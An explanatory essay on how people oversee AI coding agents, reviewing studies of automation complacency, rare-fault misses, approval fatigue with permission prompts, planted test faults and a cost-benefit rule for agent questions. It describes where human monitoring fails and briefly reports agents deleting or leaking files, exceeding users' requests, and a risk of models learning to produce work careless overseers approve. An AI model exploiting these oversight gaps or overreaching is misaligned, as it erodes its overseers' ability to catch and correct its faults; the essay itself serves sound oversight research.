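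After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines had low reliability throughout, so complacency may depend on how steady a system is as well as how good it is. When monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

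*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes such results to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks attend less to the automated one, which makes sense because a neglected manual task goes wrong at once, while an automated one usually keeps working. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, so adding a second developer wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

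If this account is right, the developer's other work matters as much as the agent's reliability. Someone who only reviews reports might stay alert longer, although half-hour sessions can't show what happens over months. A question can briefly draw the developer's attention back to a report, but she still has her own code to write.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

People also miss rare things when they search without automation. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show this "prevalence effect" too.

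People are also more likely to miss the kinds of targets that rarely appear. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a developer who often sees time-zone bugs may keep catching them but miss a rarer bug, such as code that rounds a negative number the wrong way.

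One likely cause is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Another is that someone who presses "absent" again and again may start to press it too quickly out of habit. Someone who approves one sound fix after another could likewise start to approve them too quickly.

The prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect, which is a bad sign for forcing steps that rely on delay. In other experiments, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. This resembles a marked gap, yet people didn't search more thoroughly and the effect was as large as before. However, the eye tracker gave them no reason to suspect the unseen areas, whereas a developer reading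 version B learns that no test covers the older dates.

Changing the question worked better, but didn't fully solve the problem. When Taylor and colleagues asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present, the prevalence effect disappeared. Every display has an answer to that question, so people can't get into the habit of saying no. But when Gillies and Kosovicheva had people pick an item and then decide whether it was a target, the effect returned in the second step. Asking the developer which line of a change is most likely to be wrong might make her look at the code every time, but she would still have to decide whether that line is wrong, and the correct answer would usually be no.

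### What people learn from a failure

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin studied whether people check more after seeing an automated system fail. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. Participants could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, so the researchers could count how many of the necessary readings each person opened.

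*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in one earlier experiment and 75% in another followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. These participants had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly, and this tendency was stronger in those who had never experienced the aid failing.

The higher figure came from Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. During training, some of its 24 participants experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group was less complacent about alarms afterwards and overlooked fewer faults. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and were no less likely to follow a wrong one.

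Experiencing a failure therefore seems to work better than being told that one could happen, but it teaches people mainly about that kind of failure. This helps explain how failures in training can reduce complacency even though the 2010 review concluded that training doesn't prevent automation bias. If the developer once finds a fault that the report never mentioned, she may start looking beyond its questions but still believe the next "safe to merge" verdict.

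Manzey and colleagues also found that the aid's failures affected people more strongly than good experiences with it did. This is encouraging for version B, since one question that leads to a real fault might keep the developer checking for a while. But checking doesn't always help, because some errors seemed to arise when people discounted a reading that contradicted the aid or looked at it without taking it in. Counting only their clicks would have classed these people as careful.

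### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people with at least basic Python skills as they oversaw a coding agent. Each person had six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one faulty solution that failed an automatic check, and one faulty solution that passed it, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants' work had to pass the check before they could hand it in, but they knew the check covered only basic functionality.

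In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this error, nor would testing a cancelled charge, even though cancellations were part of the task. Testing a $30 charge followed by a $30 refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero but the code would report $30.

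Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The agent's code had a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did more than the required check | 65 |
| The participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| This produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
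| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted checking.

Most of the misses came from people who did some extra checking. In 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five others, they had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not realise what it meant, much like the people in Berlin who looked at a reading without taking it in.

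Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Fix rates ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the easiest.

Participants noticed the visible failures much more readily, but a comment pointed out the problem and they couldn't hand in the task until the check passed. This contrast is better evidence that good automatic checks work than that people's attentiveness differed.

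This agent was also usually wrong, with faults in four of its six solutions. People missed most of the silent defects even though faults were common. The research on rare targets suggests they would have missed more if only 2 solutions in 100 had been faulty.

### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

Participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they failed to fix a silent defect. Average confidence was nearly the same for the defects they fixed and the ones they missed (4.30 and 4.12 in the first round). They may have based their confidence on how much they had checked and whether anything had gone wrong, without asking what their checks could reveal. One participant who ran some tests along with the required check explained, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

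Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and comparing one person's ratings with each other was more informative than comparing different people's. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low. A company could therefore learn something when a developer feels less thorough than usual, but little from comparing her rating with a colleague's.

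Behaviour was a somewhat better indicator of whether people had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes. Software that tracks keystrokes may therefore record an overseer as idle when she is reasoning carefully.

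After the first round, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though their confidence barely changed. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks revealed the defect and they recognised it more often. Every group got feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or from getting used to the tasks.

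Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct solution came in between. The researchers call this suggestive because the 11 tasks came from six people.

People fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the effect of a failure had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. The totals are also slightly inconsistent, because the reported success rate of 40% after a visible failure would be 14 of 35 tasks, but the two groups add up to 13. So we can't learn from the experiment how soon a developer relaxes after finding a fault.

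### Verification and the wear on overseers

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. It concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable to people but are often not enough to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. Very technical or very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that encourage people to verify the output independently, because putting more effort into verification has made people less complacent about wrong recommendations.

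They also cite an earlier review that found automation bias in people with only one task. Mental load seemed to matter more than the number of tasks, and people were more likely to trust a system too much when its output was hard to verify. A developer whose only task is review could therefore still become complacent if each review is hard enough.

The recommendation to promote verification is plausible, but it is based on past studies rather than a test of a particular design. The review also left out conference papers, where researchers publish much of their work on AI interfaces. Encouragement alone may not achieve much, because most of the 36 programmers already did extra checks but many lacked one that could reveal the defect.

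Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a slower change, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand over their work get less practice at it and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are badly prepared when they have to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that even experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests.

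They also warn of a possible feedback loop, in which careless approvals become training data and later models learn to produce work that careless overseers approve.

Mitchell and colleagues want AI developers to add friction at important points and to help overseers regain an overview of an agent's work. They want organisations that use agents to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep up their skills in the underlying work. Their paper argues for these measures but does not test them. Some of its evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, so it is stronger support for the claim that delegation weakens skills than for the claim that monitoring does. The result could be the same for version B, because a developer who no longer writes date code may eventually not know why 1970 matters.

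### When questions almost never lead to a fault

Suppose every report ends with a question. If 2% of fixes are faulty, and the question points to the fault in 70% of those cases, the share of questions that lead to a fault is

0.02 × 0.7 = 1.4%

That is about one question in 71. With 40 reports a week, the developer would find a fault this way roughly once every two weeks, and the other questions would reveal no fault. Once she learns that a question hardly changes the odds of a fault, she could start dismissing questions out of habit, like someone pressing "absent" in a search for rare targets.

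The agent could ask less often. If it put questions in only 10 of every 100 reports but still pointed to the same faults, 14% of its questions would lead to a fault. Those questions would be much easier to take seriously.

But the developer might then treat a report without a question as safe. A rare question works like an alarm, and Bahner and colleagues' experiment concerned faults for which an alarm system gives no alarm. In this example, the questions would miss 0.6 of the 2 faulty fixes in every 100. She might examine the reports on those fixes less closely than if the agent never asked anything.

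Questions are more promising for directing attention that people already give. Many of the 36 programmers were willing to check the code but did not know what to test. The question "What balance does the code show after a full refund?" would have led them directly to the defect. But a question can't make up for a heavy workload or for months of earlier questions that revealed no problems.

### Planting faults on purpose

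A company could make faults more common by planting some. Many countries require this in airport screening. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts an image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag. When the screener spots the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fake. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than those without it, and screeners found their work more engaging. The performance data are classified, so it is hard to tell how much the planted images help.

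Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched displays for rare letters, such as a T among Ls. In one block of trials, the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, and usually gave feedback afterwards. In an experiment with 32 people, the share of targets found in the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% without these additions to 75.6% with them, with no significant rise in false alarms.

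Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items resembling the more frequently planted target, but did not look at more items. In another experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback. Becker and colleagues therefore think the benefit comes mainly from people believing that such targets are more common, though they still recommend giving feedback.

The benefit did not spread to other targets. In one version, people searched for both T and O, but the researchers planted only one, and people found no more of the other than usual. Missed alarms had a similarly narrow effect on the Berlin participants. If a company plants only time-zone faults, it shouldn't expect its developers to get better at finding rounding faults. It also can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

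Planted faults may cause more false alarms in other settings. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. The students in Becker and colleagues' experiments hardly ever reported a letter that wasn't there, so those experiments provide little evidence about this risk. Faulty code is harder to recognise than a letter T, and a developer who expects more faults may hold back sound fixes.

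A company might also do as well with a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity (the share of real targets found) over having two people screen the images. It did not establish whether inserting known cases helps someone who screens alone.

The extra work could be considerable. In the experiment with 32 people, the researchers planted one target for every three ordinary displays. At that rate the developer would get about 13 planted faults a week on top of her 40 real reports. She sees an average of 0.8 real faults a week, so catching 7.6 percentage points more of them would mean one more every 16 weeks. She would review more than 200 planted faults for each additional real one she caught. Her gain could be larger, because her faults are much rarer than the targets in that experiment, which appeared in a fifth of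 the ordinary displays. But the experiment used letters, and nobody knows whether the result carries over to code.

The company must also keep planted faults out of its working software, even if the developer approves them, and it should reveal each one as soon as she has decided. It should tell her in advance that some reports contain planted faults, without saying which. She then knows how the system works, and the agent doesn't have to withhold anything about a real fix.

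In return, the company would learn how well its overseers are doing, which it can't judge from their confidence. At 13 a week, a developer would see about 170 planted faults in three months. If the company based them on real past faults, it could check whether she catches fewer in the third month than in the first. It could also add a specific question to half of the reports with planted faults, to see whether the questions help and whether she stops responding to them. Some reports without faults should contain similar questions, or she would soon learn that a question means a planted fault.

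## What questions cost in time and attention

The argument for version B also assumes that the errors its question catches are worth what the question costs. The most obvious cost is time. Looking up the oldest date in the database takes the developer a few minutes, and 98 times in 100 the fix was sound anyway. But a question can cost her more than time:

- **Mental effort** is how hard she has to think. Two reports can take equally long to check and leave her in very different states.
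- **False alarms** are sound fixes that she holds back because the question made her doubt them.
- **Fatigue** is the decline in her checking as the effort adds up. It also affects later reports, including those without a question.

### Measuring the load

Researchers usually measure mental effort as part of workload, which is roughly how much a task demands of a person. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. The "raw" score is the average of the six ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. It can't show when people got tired during the task or whether they missed anything.

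In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured workload, time, missed errors and false alarms in the same experiment. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse an AI agent's actions. In one scenario, a user wants the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the file contains.

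Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, on one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The same, with the exact details of the command | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
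| The same facts, with the steps that matter linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

With more evidence, people approved fewer unsafe requests, but they also refused more safe ones, took about twice as long and reported a much higher workload.

The last two screens are the most relevant to deliberate gaps in explanations. People using the log had to work out for themselves that the file contained raw invoice rows, while the last screen stated this. People took about five seconds longer with the log and approved more of the unsafe requests, although chance could explain the difference in approvals. If working out the connection had made them more alert, they should have done better with the log. The last screen didn't give a verdict, so people still had to compare the effect with the instructions.

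Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and people rated their workload once, at the end. The experiment therefore measured the effort of checking but not the fatigue that builds up over weeks.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many small actions may stop paying attention to them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and a later figure was 97%. It also reported that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command.

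Programmers describe the same habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Because these are self-reports, the true level of care is probably lower.

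The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom. The experienced users may be tired of prompts, or they may have learned which tasks the agent does well, in which case giving it more freedom may be reasonable.

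Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people still notice a dangerous request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced an ordinary command in a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

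Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm anything of theirs. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

Even so, about 83% of people missed the danger before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue can't be the main reason. A company that only cut the number of prompts could hope at best to bring people back to catching one dangerous command in six.

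Many prompts also don't tell people what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, such as by deleting or leaking them. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 reports, users had let actions through without reviewing them, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

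These reports can't show how often review fails, because people rarely publish anything about prompts that worked. But they suggest that approval prompts have two faults that need different remedies. Version B's question addresses the second because it is much more informative than a bare command, but it could make the first worse if it appears on every report.

### What overseers say they need

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve psychologists and computer scientists who had marked students' work before to check an AI's marking and then design a better interface for overseeing it. They had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

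Most of the people checking the AI's marking began by marking every answer again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and tiring, and some felt useless. Several said they had slipped back into their old role because nothing on the page made the new one clear. They wanted to know what they were responsible for and where the AI was likely to be wrong. They also wanted to do something that mattered and to talk to others doing the same job.

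All four groups designed ways to pick out the answers most worth checking, such as answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and answers from students just below the pass mark. Two groups deliberately left out a button for accepting or rejecting each answer and included only one for finishing the whole task. One of those groups also separated finding errors from correcting them, so that overseers wouldn't drift back into marking.

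The workshops did not measure whether any of these designs helped people catch more errors, and some of the participants' preferences might lead them to catch fewer. A few liked the idea of checking whichever answers were easiest or most fun. One had looked for answers with too many marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking marks away from students. An overseer who feels this way may start to avoid the errors she is good at finding.

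But their complaint about checking everything is useful to a company considering version B. A question may reduce the developer's load if it identifies which part of a change needs her judgement, but it will increase her load if she has to answer it and still read every line.

### When a question pays

A company can weigh a question's benefits against its costs with a simple rule. Adding the question pays when

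p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

The letters stand for the following:

- p is the chance that the fix is faulty.
- d is how much the question raises the chance that she catches a fault.
- L is the loss the company avoids when she catches one.
- c is the cost of the time the question takes.
- f is how much the question raises the chance that she holds back a sound fix.
- F is the cost of holding one back.

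The left side is the expected benefit. The right side is the cost of the time, which the company pays for on every fix, plus the expected cost of false alarms, which can occur only on sound fixes.

Suppose, using invented values, that the question raises detection by 19 percentage points (d = 0.19) and a fault costs $5,000. Answering takes $1 worth of time. The question also makes the developer hold back another 3 in 100 sound fixes (f = 0.03), and each fix held back costs $100.

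| Chance that the fix is faulty | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does the question pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $19.00 | $3.94 | Yes |
| 0.42% | $3.99 | $3.99 | It breaks even |
| 0.1% | $0.95 | $4.00 | No |

The earlier break-even points were far higher, at 21% for cognitive forcing and 24% for hidden verdicts, because they were based on treating a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad. Here a missed fault counts as fifty times as bad as a false alarm, so a question can be worthwhile even when faults are rare.

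About three quarters of the cost in this example comes from false alarms, in which developers hold back sound fixes. If the question took five dollars' worth of time instead of one, the break-even point would rise only to 0.84%. A company that measured only its developers' time would therefore overlook most of the cost.

Measurements from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Between the first screen and the last, detection rose by 31 points, wrongful refusals rose by 6 points and the median decision took 17 seconds longer. With the same invented prices, and time at a dollar a minute, the richer screen would break even when about 0.4% of requests were unsafe. But half the requests there were unsafe, and people would probably catch a smaller share if unsafe requests were rare.

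False alarms also vary a great deal in how much they disrupt the work. When the automated check in Claude Code wrongly blocks a safe action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so the error adds one more attempt. Anthropic still accepted more misses to avoid false alarms. The check's fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage reduced that to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a small sample of 52 real cases.

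The rule has two weaknesses. First, it describes what is worthwhile for the company, and the developer may see things differently. Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit model has a similar form but weighs what the person checking stands to gain. A fault that costs the company $5,000 may lead only to an awkward conversation for the developer. She may then reasonably skip a question that the company would want her to answer, which brings d close to zero.

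Second, it treats questions as independent of one another, which leaves out fatigue. In Anthropic's test, the share of dangerous commands that people caught fell from 17% to 5%. If the benefit of a question fell in the same proportion, d would drop from 19 points to 5.6. At a fault rate of 2%, each question would then bring in $5.59 and cost $3.94, so it would only just be worth asking. If d fell below about 4 points, a question would cost more than it brought in. A company could estimate d from planted faults and f from sound fixes.

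### Which cases to ask about

The company can limit fatigue by asking less often, but it then has to choose which fixes to ask about. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 fixes, of which 20 are faulty. A fault costs $32,000 in the 100 fixes that affect customer records and $2,000 in the other 900, and faults are equally common in both groups. The average cost of a fault is still $5,000, and the other values are also the same as in the invented example. The table uses this average for the fixes that the AI is least sure about.

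| Fixes that get a question | Faulty fixes among them | Loss averted | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20 | $19,000 | $3,940 | $15,060 |
| 100 chosen at random | 2 | $1,900 | $394 | $1,506 |
| The 100 that affect customer records | 2 | $12,160 | $394 | $11,766 |
| The 100 the AI is least sure about, if most faults are among them | 14 | $13,300 | $358 | $12,942 |
| The 100 the AI is least sure about, if it is confident about every faulty fix | 0 | $0 | $400 | −$400 |

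Asking every time comes out best in the table, but that result depends on the assumption that the thousandth question works as well as the first. If fatigue reduced d to 5.6 points when every report had a question, the net gain would fall to about $1,650. Even a drop in d from 19 points to 15 would make it better to ask only about customer records, provided those rarer questions kept their full effect.

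Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared some of these approaches. 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight safe actions through and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The third group set a rule in advance (always allow, ask or never allow) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

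| | Ask about every action | AI model chooses | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who saw only ten prompts were no better at refusing the excessive actions than people who saw all 18, so fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to more careful answers. But a session lasted only about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for people to tire much.

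The users' own rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 81% of them and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, almost everyone was happy for the assistant to phone the airport, although nobody had asked it to. Yan added people to the third group later, so not everyone in it was assigned at random.

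Asking more questions when the stakes are higher fits what many programmers already do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The stakes of a change are also often easier to judge than its chance of being wrong. But as the invoice example shows, a harmless-looking action can complete a harmful series, and a rule based only on the latest step won't trigger a question.

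Agents have less need to ask questions when their actions can be undone, because less is at stake. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted users less. In another 11 tasks, commands had hidden destructive effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of these, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Some actions, such as leaking a password, can't be undone, so the system still asks before an agent opens sensitive files.

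In a long task, the company also has to decide when to ask. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate this from the time people spend. Each check takes a little time, but the longer an agent runs without one, the more steps someone has to search and the agent has to redo if something goes wrong. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and mistakes carry forward, a 30-step task will contain a mistake 45% of the time. They use a model to choose the checkpoints that minimise the total expected time. In a test with 48 people, these checkpoints cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% preferred them.

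The model assumes that a person who checks will always recognise a mistake, but an overseer may not. In Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study of eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also minimises time rather than harm, so it would need a term for the damage that a missed error causes.

**Asking overseers questions when the AI is unsure** appeals to them because it seems to direct them to where they can help most. One of the psychologists in the marking workshops wanted to start with the AI's least confident marks for this reason. Confidence-based routing improved the fact-checking results at Google DeepMind, but this approach depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong.

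Yan found this pattern in a separate test of an AI model that sorted software tools by what they could do, so that a user's rules could block the dangerous ones. The model let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. Sending its low-confidence answers to the user reduced this only to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. The model was confident about most of its dangerous mistakes.

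A company can avoid some of this by choosing cases without relying on the AI's opinion of its own work. A program can record which code the tests never ran, whether a change affects customer records and whether anyone could reverse it. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest estimating each step's chance of success from past results.

Asking at random finds few faults per question, but it can reveal errors that every other method overlooks. If the developer thoroughly checks four random fixes a week, she will examine about 200 in a year. At a true fault rate of 2%, about four of those will be faulty, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. But if she found 20, the company would know that the agent was wrong far more often than it had assumed, and that questions it had dismissed as too time-consuming might be worth asking.
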